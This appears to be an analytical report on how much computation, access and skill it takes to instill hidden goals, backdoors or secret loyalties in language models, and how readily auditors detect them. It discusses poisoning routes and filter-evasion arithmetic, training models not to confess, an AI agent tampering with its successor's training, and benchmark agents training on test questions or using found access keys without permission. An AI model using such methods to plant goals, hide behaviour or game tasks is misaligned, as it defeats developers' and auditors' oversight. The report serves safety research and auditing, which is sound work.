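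The fraction is still useful to a developer who is already paying for pretraining and wants to know how much extra documents would add to the bill. But even then it can mislead. Nutter and colleagues point out that after any change to the pretraining data, a developer has to repeat all the later training before seeing the effect on the finished assistant. Even if the extra documents are a tiny share of the tokens, testing them means redoing the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

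Regulators use computation to help decide who counts as a model's provider. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting how it was trained, and someone who modifies another company's model may become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for such modifications of more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one that poses systemic risk.

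For Llama 3.3 70B, a third of the estimated pretraining computation is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 550,000 times what the animal-welfare adapter needed. Crossing the threshold by fine-tuning all the weights would require training on about 5 trillion tokens. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has effectively built a new model and should document it, and it exempts small companies that adapt a model for their customers from that work. But it does not measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. On current evidence, someone could instill a harmful goal and remain far below it.

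### What the training figure leaves out

Producing the training data also takes computation. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write the 40,000 documents for each behaviour. Anthropic doesn't publish that model's size, so outsiders can't calculate the FLOP exactly. If it had 70 billion parameters, writing 13.63 million tokens at 2N FLOP each would take 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, half as much as training the adapter on them. That excludes reading the prompts and writing any drafts the team discarded. The AI Act's recitals count synthetic data generation towards a model's training computation, but research papers seldom do.

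Choosing data can take more computation than training on it. In one experiment in *DATE-LM*, selecting training examples by comparing their effects on the weights took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and the training then took an hour and a half.

Testing also costs money. To measure how strongly each model showed its behaviour, Nutter and colleagues collected 200 responses, which took an average of 210 seconds on one H200, or about 15 cents of GPU time at $2.50 an hour. Grading the responses with another language model cost an average of $3.70 per model tested, about 25 times as much as producing them and nearly half the lower estimate for training the adapter.

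Reinforcement learning would widen the gap. In this kind of training, the model writes many answers, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each token costs 2N FLOP to write and 6N to train on. If training uses only a share s of the tokens that the model writes, the cost per token used is

N · (2/s + 6)

With s at one in ten, that is 26N, more than four times what the standard formula gives, without counting the grader's computation. FLOP also understate the time that rollouts take, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chip is often idle while it waits for data from memory. Neither worked example involved rollouts, but a study that instills a goal by reinforcement learning should report how many tokens the model wrote as well as how many it trained on.

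### Counting every model involved

Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests without any change to its weights, offers a good template for this kind of accounting. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object to the usual practice of reporting how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, because one attempt can take far more computation than another. They add up the FLOP for every model that takes part: the target, the judge that decides whether the attack worked and, in some attacks, a further model that rewrites the prompt. For the simplest attack, which puts the request into a ready-made template, one attempt costs

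2 · N_target · (tokens in the reply) + 2 · N_judge · (tokens the judge reads)

They then plot the success rate against total FLOP and report the FLOP at which half the attacks have succeeded. This is C(S), the effort needed to reach a success threshold S, with S set to 50% and effort measured in FLOP. If an attack never reaches 50%, they record C(S) as infinite.

The method reveals differences between attacks that can't be seen in their success rates. All three attacks tested against the base version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, succeeded every time within ten attempts. Reaching a 50% success rate took 9 trillion FLOP with templates and 59 trillion with an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for effective text.

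Readers can also use the published formula to check the totals, and some are inconsistent with the paper's other figures. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads about 2,000 tokens per attempt. One judgement should therefore take about 32 trillion FLOP, which is more than the published total for several attacks. The totals would fit much better if the judge read about 500 tokens, so the lengths in the paper may be in another unit, such as characters.

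When an attack on a small model takes little computation, most of that computation goes to the judge model that reads the replies. For a target with half a billion parameters, Ehghaghi and colleagues report 8.2 trillion FLOP for the template attack, of which the target's reply accounts for at most about 0.3 trillion. They conclude that the attack takes only 2.8 times as much computation on a 7-billion-parameter target. This ratio is small because the judge uses the same computation per token whatever the target, while a reply of the same length takes 14 times as much computation from the larger target. If the attacker read the replies personally instead, the total would rise much faster with model size. The judge's computation should therefore be included but reported separately.

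An account in the same style for the animal-welfare model might look like this:

| Item | Tokens | FLOP | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the documents | 13.63 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 70-billion-parameter writer, no prompts or drafts |
| Training the adapter | 13.63 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4ND, no padding |
| Further training not to admit to the behaviour | 4.94 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4ND, no padding |
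| Writing 200 test responses | 100,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 500 tokens each |
| Grading the responses | unknown | unknown | $3.70; size of the grader not public |

The token counts for the two rounds of training come from Nutter and colleagues. The known items add up to 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly twice the figure for training the adapter alone. That total covers only one successful attempt and leaves out the work of writing the conversations for the second round.

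## What access, skill and preparation are needed?

Training the animal-welfare adapter cost about $8 in GPU time by the lower estimate, but only for someone who already had the weights, the training code and 40,000 suitable documents. A person who can only post text on the web could not run that training, however much they spent. The effect of a given amount of data or computation therefore depends on what access a person has.

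### Five levels of access

| Access level | What the person controls | Who pays for the computation | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | the wording of some pages that a developer may collect | the developer | filters, chance and later training |
| Data from a contractor | examples that the developer has ordered | the developer | checks on delivered data, contracts and the law |
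| A provider's fine-tuning service | the training data and a few settings, for a private copy | the customer | the provider's screening and terms of use |
| Downloadable weights | everything about their own copy | whoever trains it | getting anyone else to use the copy |
| A position inside the developer | training data, filters, settings and perhaps the weights | the developer | access controls, logs, colleagues and prosecution |

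Levels of access differ in how many people they make it possible to affect, as well as in how much control they give. Someone with downloaded weights controls the training completely but affects only the people who use that copy. A contractor has much less control but may affect every user of a commercial model.

Anyone can try to poison a model by publishing text on the web, but an outsider can't control or know whether a document will get through the filters, enter the training data or change the model as intended. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". Their real-world example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They say that this let users bypass the model's safeguards. The article they cite was co-written by Pliny, so it isn't an independent account. It also describes a backdoor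 rather than an instilled goal.

They doubt that this route can instill a sophisticated loyalty, which would lead a model to scheme on someone's behalf in varied situations without needing a trigger. Such a loyalty may require precise changes in behaviour that are hard to make so indirectly. Experiments by Tice and colleagues offer some support, since roughly 5 billion tokens of text about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate of misaligned choices only slightly. But nobody wrote those documents to create a loyalty, so the question remains open. The doubt may also not apply to more capable models.

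A contractor can deliver text directly to a developer, because developers buy examples for post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Banerjee and Aarne say that most post-training data comes from private sources, which puts it out of reach of people without inside access. They think this data is probably vetted less strictly than web text, because developers expect attacks to come from outside. They recommend closer scrutiny of data from outside suppliers, and say that suppliers still need a credible way to show that nobody has tampered with it, such as a record of everyone who handled each file.

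On a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads data and pays for the training, but the provider keeps the weights. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from commercial models this way. Jobs cost an average of $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours, while their jobs on open-weight models took about 15 minutes on H100s. The models were not the same and the provider's price covers more than computation, so the difference can't be attributed only to lacking the weights. Two of the three services they used screened customers' training data and the third did not, so obstacles varied even within this level of access.

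A fine-tuning service can also give customers access to models that few of them could run themselves. *Pick Your Poison* used such a service to fine-tune Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in about ten minutes of GPU time per run. But the fine-tuning changes only the customer's private copy, and the provider's other customers keep using the original.

Someone who downloads the weights faces no such screening. Lamerton and Roger had this level of access, and their definition of a narrow secret loyalty requires it to be in the model before deployment. Their 60,237 conversations therefore measure the effort of making a loyal model, but not of persuading a company or a government office to adopt it. An attacker might try to skip that step by replacing a developer's real model with an altered copy. Banerjee and Aarne say developers can guard against such swaps by signing each saved version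 of the weights and regularly comparing the model in use with a recorded fingerprint. This is much harder during training, when the weights keep changing.

An insider has both control and reach. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, and about junior engineers, who handle the data and weights directly with less scrutiny. They say AI agents could also be insiders, since companies already use models to write code and a misaligned one might tamper with the training of its successor. They describe obstacles such as requiring several people to approve a change, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and dividing work on the data filters so that no one person understands them all. An insider also risks prosecution, although US computer-fraud law is untested against employees who use legitimate access to alter a model.

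Many of these controls are recommendations, and Banerjee and Aarne don't measure how much effort it takes to defeat them. They say many of the controls would slow down ordinary work, which discourages companies from adopting them. The difficulty of the inside route therefore depends on which controls each developer has adopted, and outsiders can rarely find that out.

### The same 250 documents

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant their gibberish backdoor. For someone who can only post on the web, that is the number that must reach the training data, and the number to publish may be far higher. If the developer collects a share q of the documents and its filter removes a share f of those, then:

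documents to publish = 250 / (q · (1 − f))

To show how accurate a filter would have to be, Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker then needs 1,000 times as much poison, or 250,000 documents. At their estimate of 1,150 tokens per document, that is still only 0.00029% of the training data. With a filter that catches 99%, 25,000 documents would be enough.

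The example assumes that the developer collects everything, so q is 1. If the developer collected only one document in ten, the attacker would have to publish ten times as many. The example extends a result from models of up to 13 billion parameters to one almost 400 times as large. It also treats the filter's mistakes as independent, although 250,000 documents built on the same pattern would resemble each other closely. A filter that caught one would probably catch nearly all of them, and publishing more would hardly help.

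At the other levels, the number of documents stays near 250, but the effort differs. A contractor has to get 250 documents past whatever checks the developer makes, and is paid for delivering them. Someone with the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model could train on them in about two minutes on one GPU, though the result might differ from mixing them in during pretraining. A researcher repeating the original experiment at that size would need about $45,000 of computing for one model. An insider might add the documents to a dataset in minutes, after spending years getting a job with that access.

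These cases can't be compared on a single scale because they involve different resources: luck, employment, money and legal risk. According to Forethought, researchers have yet to test how feasible different attack routes are.

### Run cost and development cost

Most published prices are run costs, meaning the cost of one training run that worked. The development cost covers all the work that led to that run, including failed attempts. *Pick Your Poison* is unusual in giving enough information to estimate both, at least for computing. Its estimate of $75–150 for 76 GPU-hours implies about $1–2 per GPU-hour, the rate behind the dollar figures in the other rows.

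| What the figure covers | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One short training run with a basic test | 0.05 | 5–10 cents |
| One complete search for effective poisoned examples | 76 | $75–150 |
| All the reported experiments | 5,000–8,000 | $5,000–16,000 |
| The same, with preliminary work | 10,000–16,000 | $10,000–32,000 |

The figure in the last row is at least 200,000 times the figure in the first. Someone could report either as the effort required to plant this backdoor and cite the same paper.

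The first row applies to someone who already has the finished training data and wants to repeat the result. Few people have that data, because the team withheld its finished sets of poisoned examples, along with its backdoored models. The team did release its code, so the second row is the better figure for someone repeating the work from public materials. With 16 GPUs, the whole search takes about five and a half hours.

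A first success would take somewhere between 76 GPU-hours and the figure in the last row. Besides planting a backdoor, the team compared its approach with many others, repeated the work on several models and tested each part of the design. An attacker could skip most of that, but nobody could have known at the outset which experiments would be unnecessary. None of the rows includes the time of the paper's five authors, which may well have cost more than the GPUs.

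Development cost matters less as more people reuse the result. If development takes D GPU-hours and each repetition takes r, the average over n uses is

average cost = D / n + r

If developing a method takes 10,000 GPU-hours (D) and each use takes another 76 (r), the average per use is 10,076 GPU-hours for one use, 1,076 for ten and 86 for a thousand. An evaluator should therefore use D to judge whether a state or a well-funded company could develop a new method, and r to judge whether many small groups could copy it.

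The preparation needed depends on what researchers have released. Anyone who wants one of the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues released needs only to download it. A person who wants a model loyal to someone else can follow a published procedure, but still has to write new data and train on it. Nutter and colleagues did an intermediate amount of work, retraining four of the behaviours from the existing documents. They took the settings they report from the record of each run rather than from the defaults in their scripts, which can differ from the settings a team actually used.

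### Reporting the search

Language processing researchers were arguing about unreported development effort well before anyone built model organisms. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues pointed out that papers usually reported the best model's score without saying how many versions had been tried. Training a model requires choosing settings such as the learning rate, and a team that tries 100 combinations of settings will probably find a better one than a team that tries five. The best score therefore depends partly on how many combinations the team tried.

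They proposed reporting the score a team could expect from the best of n trials, for every n up to the number it had run. If F(v) is the share of single trials that score v or less, and the trials are independent, the chance that the best of n scores no more than v is

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

The expected best score follows from this, and plotting it against n gives a curve that rises as the search gets longer. Dodge and colleagues applied the method to published comparisons and found several in which a larger or smaller search would have changed the winner. The computation required to reach a published result ranged from hours to weeks. Reporting rules have since moved toward disclosing this effort. The NeurIPS conference's checklist, for example, asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computation than the experiments in the paper.

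*Pick Your Poison* shows how large the effect can be for backdoors. In one experiment, the team trained a model 1,500 times, each time on 200 clean examples and four randomly chosen poisoned ones. The backdoor worked on 4% of test prompts on average, but on 39% with the poisoned set that did best on separate validation prompts. A report that four examples gave 39% would be true, but it would leave out the other 1,499 attempts and about 75 GPU-hours. The paper concludes that claims about the vulnerability of a fine-tuning process mean little unless they state how hard the attacker searched.

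A study that claims instilling a goal was easy should likewise state at least how many full training runs it made, how it chose the one it reports and how many earlier versions of the training data it discarded. The number of runs is easy to report for a benchmark such as *TamperBench*, which always runs 40 trials. In ordinary research, people change the data, the settings and even the definition of the behaviour as they go, so they can't work out the number of attempts later unless they keep a log from the beginning.

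### Measuring skill

Computing records can show how many runs a team made, but not how much skill it needed. Banerjee and Aarne describe the skill of possible attackers in words, rating the technical capability of nation-states as very high, that of insiders as high and that of terrorist groups as moderate. They expect terrorist groups to be limited to crude poisoning of public datasets, and they leave out most financially motivated criminals because they think the profits wouldn't justify the technical difficulty. These are reasonable judgements rather than measurements, and better tools could make them obsolete.

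The simplest measure is person-hours, the total time that people spend on the task. It means little without a description of their skill, because an afternoon's work for someone who fine-tunes models every week could take a beginner a month. Researchers could record skill by asking how many models each participant has trained, or by setting a short practical test. For claims about misuse, the most informative measure would be the success rate of novices. Researchers could give people who have never trained a model the published code, a harmless goal to instill, a GPU and a deadline, and count how many reach a stated success threshold.

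Such a study would have to include the time of participants who failed, or readers would greatly underestimate the effort. Suppose that ten novices each have 20 hours, four succeed after six hours on average, and the other six run out of time. The group has spent 144 hours on four working models, or 36 hours for each.

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that measured how long people or AI agents take to build a model organism, though one may exist. Claims about the skill required currently seem to be based on impressions.

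The closest thing to a test with people was a weekend research competition in July 2026, which a participant describes in a forum post, *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai* (2026). The organiser, Apart Research, offered five tracks, one of which asked entrants to build reproducible models with secret loyalties. The organisers presumably thought that someone could do this in a weekend. The participant instead audited a model that the organisers supplied, and does not report how many entrants built models or how long it took them.

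There is more evidence on AI agents, but it comes from ordinary training tasks. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small base model, one H100 and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. It covers four base models and seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. At $2.50 an hour, the GPU time for each attempt costs $25, plus the cost of running the agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which repeats the experiment with newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the four base models average 7.5% and their official instruction-tuned versions average 51.1%. In the original study, models trained by agents generally scored lower than the official versions, but beat them in some narrow cases. For instance, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions.

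These results show that agents can choose data, write training code and run it without help. It is less clear what they imply about instilling a goal. Improving a mathematics score may be harder, because the model has to get better at something, while instilling a loyalty mostly redirects abilities the model already has. But an agent can use a mathematics test to measure its progress exactly. Someone instilling a goal also has to create the test, and check that the behaviour doesn't appear where it shouldn't.

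*AutoTrainess* (2026) suggests a way to measure how much packaged expertise helps. It compares agents that have only basic command-line tools with agents that also have a structured training interface that incorporates human knowledge of how to train models. The difference in scores estimates what that knowledge contributes. A study could do the same with novices, giving half of them a published toolkit and the other half only the papers. But tools may not make up for every lack of skill. The paper reports that smaller models performed poorly as agents.

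Expert knowledge about model organisms is still changing, so it is hard to package. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into their demonstration data, but Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data. Wang and colleagues tested their advice on models trained to answer medical questions, so it may not apply to political loyalties. The measured skill requirement also depends on the success threshold, because a novice who checked only whether the behaviour appeared might quickly produce a model that an expert would reject.

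Examiners also have to guard against shortcuts in any timed test. In *PostTrainBench*, some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished instruction-tuned model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An agent asked to build a model with a hidden goal could submit one that researchers had already released. The examiners would need to check where the weights came from, or choose a goal that no published model has.

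## How easily can the goal be found afterwards?

For some purposes, a goal that any tester would find in one conversation is good enough. A researcher who is learning to audit models may even prefer an easy case. But a loyalty planted in a model that a company will test before release has to go undetected in those tests, and the work needed to achieve that should be counted as part of the effort.

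Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, added a second round of training to discourage confession in *AuditBench*, because their models often admitted to the hidden behaviour when asked. A study that reports only the first round gives the effort required to produce a model that often confesses.

### Residual detectability and false alarms

Residual detectability is the probability that a stated auditor, with stated access, knowledge and budget, identifies the behaviour after training:

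D(auditor, access, knowledge, budget) = P(the auditor identifies the behaviour)

Access may mean only chatting with the model (black-box) or also reading its weights and activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text (white-box). Some auditors also have the original model to compare it with, which makes the task much easier. Knowledge is what the auditor suspects beforehand, and the budget is the number of questions, tokens or hours allowed. "Identifies" also needs a definition, because an auditor who reports that a model's training involved cakes has found less than one who lists the false facts it learned about them.

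D is easy to inflate, since an auditor who accuses every model of every fault scores 100%. A study should therefore also report the false-alarm rate F, the probability that the same auditor reports a hidden behaviour in a clean model. If a share π of all models has a hidden goal, the probability that an accused model really has one is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a hidden goal, and an auditor detects 58% of these but also accuses 10% of clean models. Only about 0.6% of the accusations would be correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase that to just 1%, whereas cutting the false accusation rate to 0.1% would increase it to 37%.

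*LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which tests a backdoor detector for classifiers, reports false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models, a rate of 25%. The automatic repair that followed these false alarms reduced accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average, and never by more than 4.7.

### *AuditBench*'s automated audits

The auditor in *AuditBench* is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counts the audit as a success if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 tool configurations and audited each of the 56 target models 16 times with each configuration, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

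The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. When the agent had to write the openings itself, text completion did no better than chat. Both text-completion setups gave the agent the same access to the target, so about 23 points of D came from using that access well.

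The results behind these averages vary widely between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read conversations that the auditing program Petri had held with the target, it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 audits and the deferring habit in 41. For one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent failed in all 16 audits with chat alone and succeeded in all 16 with another tool. D for that model could therefore be 0% or 100%, depending on the tool.

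The training method also mattered. With the milder training against confession, the best tool reached 86.6% on models trained on synthetic documents. It helped much less on models trained on demonstrations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. Similarly, with the milder training, five white-box configurations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but left it at about 34% on demonstration-trained ones.

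Both groups had the same fourteen behaviours and the same base model, so the way a goal was instilled can change how easily an auditor finds it. One plausible reason is that the documents describe the behaviour in words, and a tool that has the model continue plain text can elicit similar descriptions. A model trained on demonstrations learned the behaviour without being trained on a description of it. The number of examples, 6,000 conversations and 40,000 documents, doesn't show this difference in how easily the goal can be found.

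Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse at finding the goal. One tool adjusts the target's activations to make its answers more honest, but the adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool was used to audit a model that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. It identified features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. D therefore depends on the auditor's judgement as well as on what the model reveals, and a more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

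The success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models had one and the agent always had to make ten guesses. Even in a model with nothing planted, an auditor might correctly report a fault, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the base model's existing quirks.

### Looking inside the model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known audit by people. The researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of its reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. One useful method was to inspect the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which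 separates them into recognisable features.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The same people can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer. This is one reason researchers have turned to automated auditors, which can be run from scratch any number of times.

Later work on an open copy of this model shows that an auditor can find many of the behaviours a goal produces without finding the goal. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes models describe behaviours they have learned. The copy's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. The answers never mentioned the goal of getting high scores from the reward model, which connects the behaviours. An auditor might infer that goal from the 16 behaviours,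 but a study should still report detection of the behaviours separately from detection of the goal.

Comparing a model with its original can reveal much more. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through each fine-tuned model and its original. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in activations h:

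δ_j = average over passages of (h_tuned − h_original)

They then translated δ into the words the model most associates with it. They also added δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked one model, which had learned false facts about baking, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about the science of cakes.

The tests covered 33 models, built on seven base models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent with these clues and five questions identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the clues did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. When the agents also had to get most of the specifics right, the rates were 30% with the clues and 1% without them. The same audit can therefore have a D of 91% or 30%, depending on how much the auditor has to identify.

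### Are the traces an artefact?

Minder and colleagues warn that the traces may come from the way researchers build model organisms. Every text in a narrow training set is about the same subject, so a model can reduce its error by representing that subject regardless of what it is reading. They tested this by removing δ from the activations of three models. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the traces were a form of overfitting.

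Chat training on many subjects left few traces or none. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data removed most of the traces that narrow training leaves, although some models then learned the intended facts less well. Auditors who practise on narrowly trained models may therefore overestimate how well their tools would work on a goal acquired another way.

Some differences in detection could also be due to differences in the strength of the behaviour, which *AuditBench* did not control for. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for it in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They took two base models of about a billion parameters and instilled three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that nearly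 all the models trained to have a given behaviour showed it about equally often.

Four white-box tools still gave very different results for different training methods. The methods that left the clearest traces differed by behaviour, base model and tool. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences, since retraining the cake models with the data in different orders changed the results very little.

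Their results only partly support the warning from Minder and colleagues. The behaviour was often harder to identify when the team worked it into a developer's original post-training data, which is closer to how a model might acquire a goal naturally. But mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the traces. In eight comparisons using one tool, it substantially lowered the auditor's accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Both base models were small and the behaviours were benign, so the results may differ for a harmful goal in a large model.

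Wang and colleagues point to the opposite problem, that damage from training can make a behaviour harder to find. They re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It revealed the behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In another set of models, trained to answer only yes or no, one gave no explanation when asked to explain its decision. The behaviour may seem well hidden in such a model when the model is merely broken. These are correlations, though, and don't prove that the damage caused the failed audits.

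Narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces in a model. These are a nuisance for someone studying goals that arise by accident, but they are partly a real result for someone measuring the effort required to instill a goal on purpose, because many of the low published estimates are for narrow fine-tuning. Another method may leave fainter traces, but the effort it requires has to be measured separately. It would be a mistake to combine the low effort of one method with the low detectability of another.

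### Inspecting the training data

These audits all examine a finished model. A developer can also look for poisoned examples before training, and may have a very different chance of success. Black-box audits rarely exposed the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger instilled, but a language model that read samples of the training data could pick out poisoned conversations. It did so less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

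In other cases, examining the model reveals more than reading the data. One model that Minder and colleagues tested had acquired a love of cats from training only on lists of numbers. The agent with the activation differences could tell that cats were involved without asking the model any questions. Shenoy and colleagues audited nine models whose harmful fine-tuning might have been impossible to recognise from the data. With their adapter, an automated audit identified the models' willingness to answer harmful requests in 57.8% of attempts.

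A data inspector has one advantage, which is that a single confirmed poisoned example is enough to start an investigation. If a screening program recognises each poisoned document with probability r, independently of the others, its chance of flagging at least one of n is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A program with only a 1% chance of recognising each poisoned document would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 250. False alarms would be the main difficulty. If documents average 1,000 tokens, Souly and colleagues trained their largest poisoned models on about 260 million of them. A program that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would send reviewers about 260,000 clean documents along with two or three poisoned ones. The program's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, as with a filter on web text.

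A fine-tuning set of 6,000 conversations is much easier to check, since people could read all of it. But a company that buys or downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the data and can examine only the model.

### Why a detection figure needs a date

Detection figures go out of date because researchers can keep auditing the same released models with new tools. Using *AuditBench*'s original honesty tool, which gave it false leads, the agent found the hidden behaviour in about 35 to 39% of audits of document-trained models. Months later, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported about 83 to 91% on the same groups of models, with the same kind of access and a better tool of the same type. The earlier figure therefore did not show that such tools can't work on these models.

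Comparisons between tools go out of date too. In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues reported that their adapter raised the agent's success rate on *AuditBench* to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. In the benchmark's current version, its own best tool reaches 58.0%, which reduces the adapter's lead from six points to one.

The adapter also has a high false-alarm rate. It often makes models claim behaviours from its training set when they have none of them. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of responses from *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. This difference is a useful signal, though it comes from only two sandbagging models.

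Another new method tests whether a model already has a behaviour by measuring how much effort it takes to instill it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a suspect model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small share of the trainable weights. A model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden context learns to show it in other contexts sooner than a clean model does, because part of the training needed to instill it took place before the test.

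The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the clean original model, most clearly when 10 to 20% of the adapter's weights could change. All seven had learned from demonstrations, the kind of training that had made the larger *AuditBench* models harder to audit. The method used 200 examples for each model, which only had to resemble its hidden behaviour. But Kane and colleagues selected models that already showed their behaviour clearly, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor also has to suspect the right kind of behaviour before choosing the examples.

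A published D therefore depends on the tools available when it was measured. As long as a model stays available, auditors can add new tools to the old ones, so the best achievable D should rise or stay level. Repeating an old audit helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent chance of success. With an independent 35.5% chance, five audits in a row would all fail only 11% of the time, but chat failed 16 times out of 16 on the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. A different tool helped there.

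A detection figure should come with enough detail for a later reader to see what has changed since. For example, *AuditBench*'s best overall result, from 2026, is 58.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved this using chat and helper-assisted text completion, with 25,000 tokens, ten guesses and no prior knowledge of the behaviour. The 56 models tested were based on Llama 3.3 70B, and all had a planted behaviour, so there is no false-alarm rate.

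## Do harmful and harmless goals cost the same?

Most studies instill only one kind of goal, so they can't show whether harmful goals take less effort to instill than good ones. Lamerton and Roger, for example, instilled a secret loyalty and compared it only with a harmless fixed-trigger backdoor, which differed from it in several other ways. Even so, when a study instills a harmful goal with little effort, people often take it as evidence that harmful goals take less effort than good ones.

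### What a fair test holds fixed

Suppose a researcher instills one harmful goal and one harmless goal, and the harmful one needs half as many examples. The researcher can attribute this difference to harmfulness only if the two cases match in everything else that affects effort.

| Hold fixed | How a mismatch could mislead |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The model may already show one of the behaviours before training. |
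| Training method | Documents and demonstrations may need different numbers of examples. |
| Data quality | A model that writes the training data may write weak or half-hearted harmful examples. |
| Budget | One goal may get more attempts and a longer search for good settings. |
| Success threshold | One goal may reach 50% first and the other 95% first. |
| Breadth | One goal may apply in every conversation and the other only in rare ones. |
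| Audit | One goal may have to stay hidden while the other can be obvious. |

Data quality is hard to match between harmful and harmless goals. Sheshadri and colleagues had a "helpful-only" version of Claude write the *AuditBench* demonstrations, presumably because an ordinary version might have refused to play some of the roles. They also found that, in the data for their stronger training against confession, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. Models trained on this data invented the user's next message in about a fifth of the audit transcripts that the team scanned. The team corrected the data and retrained the models. If a mistake like this affected only the harmful half of a comparison, its effects could easily be mistaken for effects of the goal's harmfulness.

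The audit requirement adds effort for harmful goals in particular. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before any training against confession, and on about 2% after the stronger version of that training. Someone who wants a model to prefer Italian food can skip that training, but a harmless goal that had to stay secret would need it too, because the extra effort comes from the need for secrecy.

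### Why the starting model matters most

Most released chat models have already had training to be harmless, so a harmless goal usually starts closer to what the model does anyway. A simple formula separates this head start from any real difference in difficulty. Let r₀ be the rate of the behaviour before training and S the success threshold, and suppose that each unit of effort raises the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(r / (1 − r)), by a constant amount k. Then:

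effort = (log-odds of S − log-odds of r₀) / k

With a threshold of 90%, a behaviour that starts at 1% needs about three times as much effort as one that starts at 50%, even with the same k. A harmful goal could therefore take more effort because the behaviour starts at a lower rate (r₀) or because it responds less to the same effort (a smaller k). Only the second would mean the goal is harder to learn. The first depends on what the developer did earlier and might disappear with another model.

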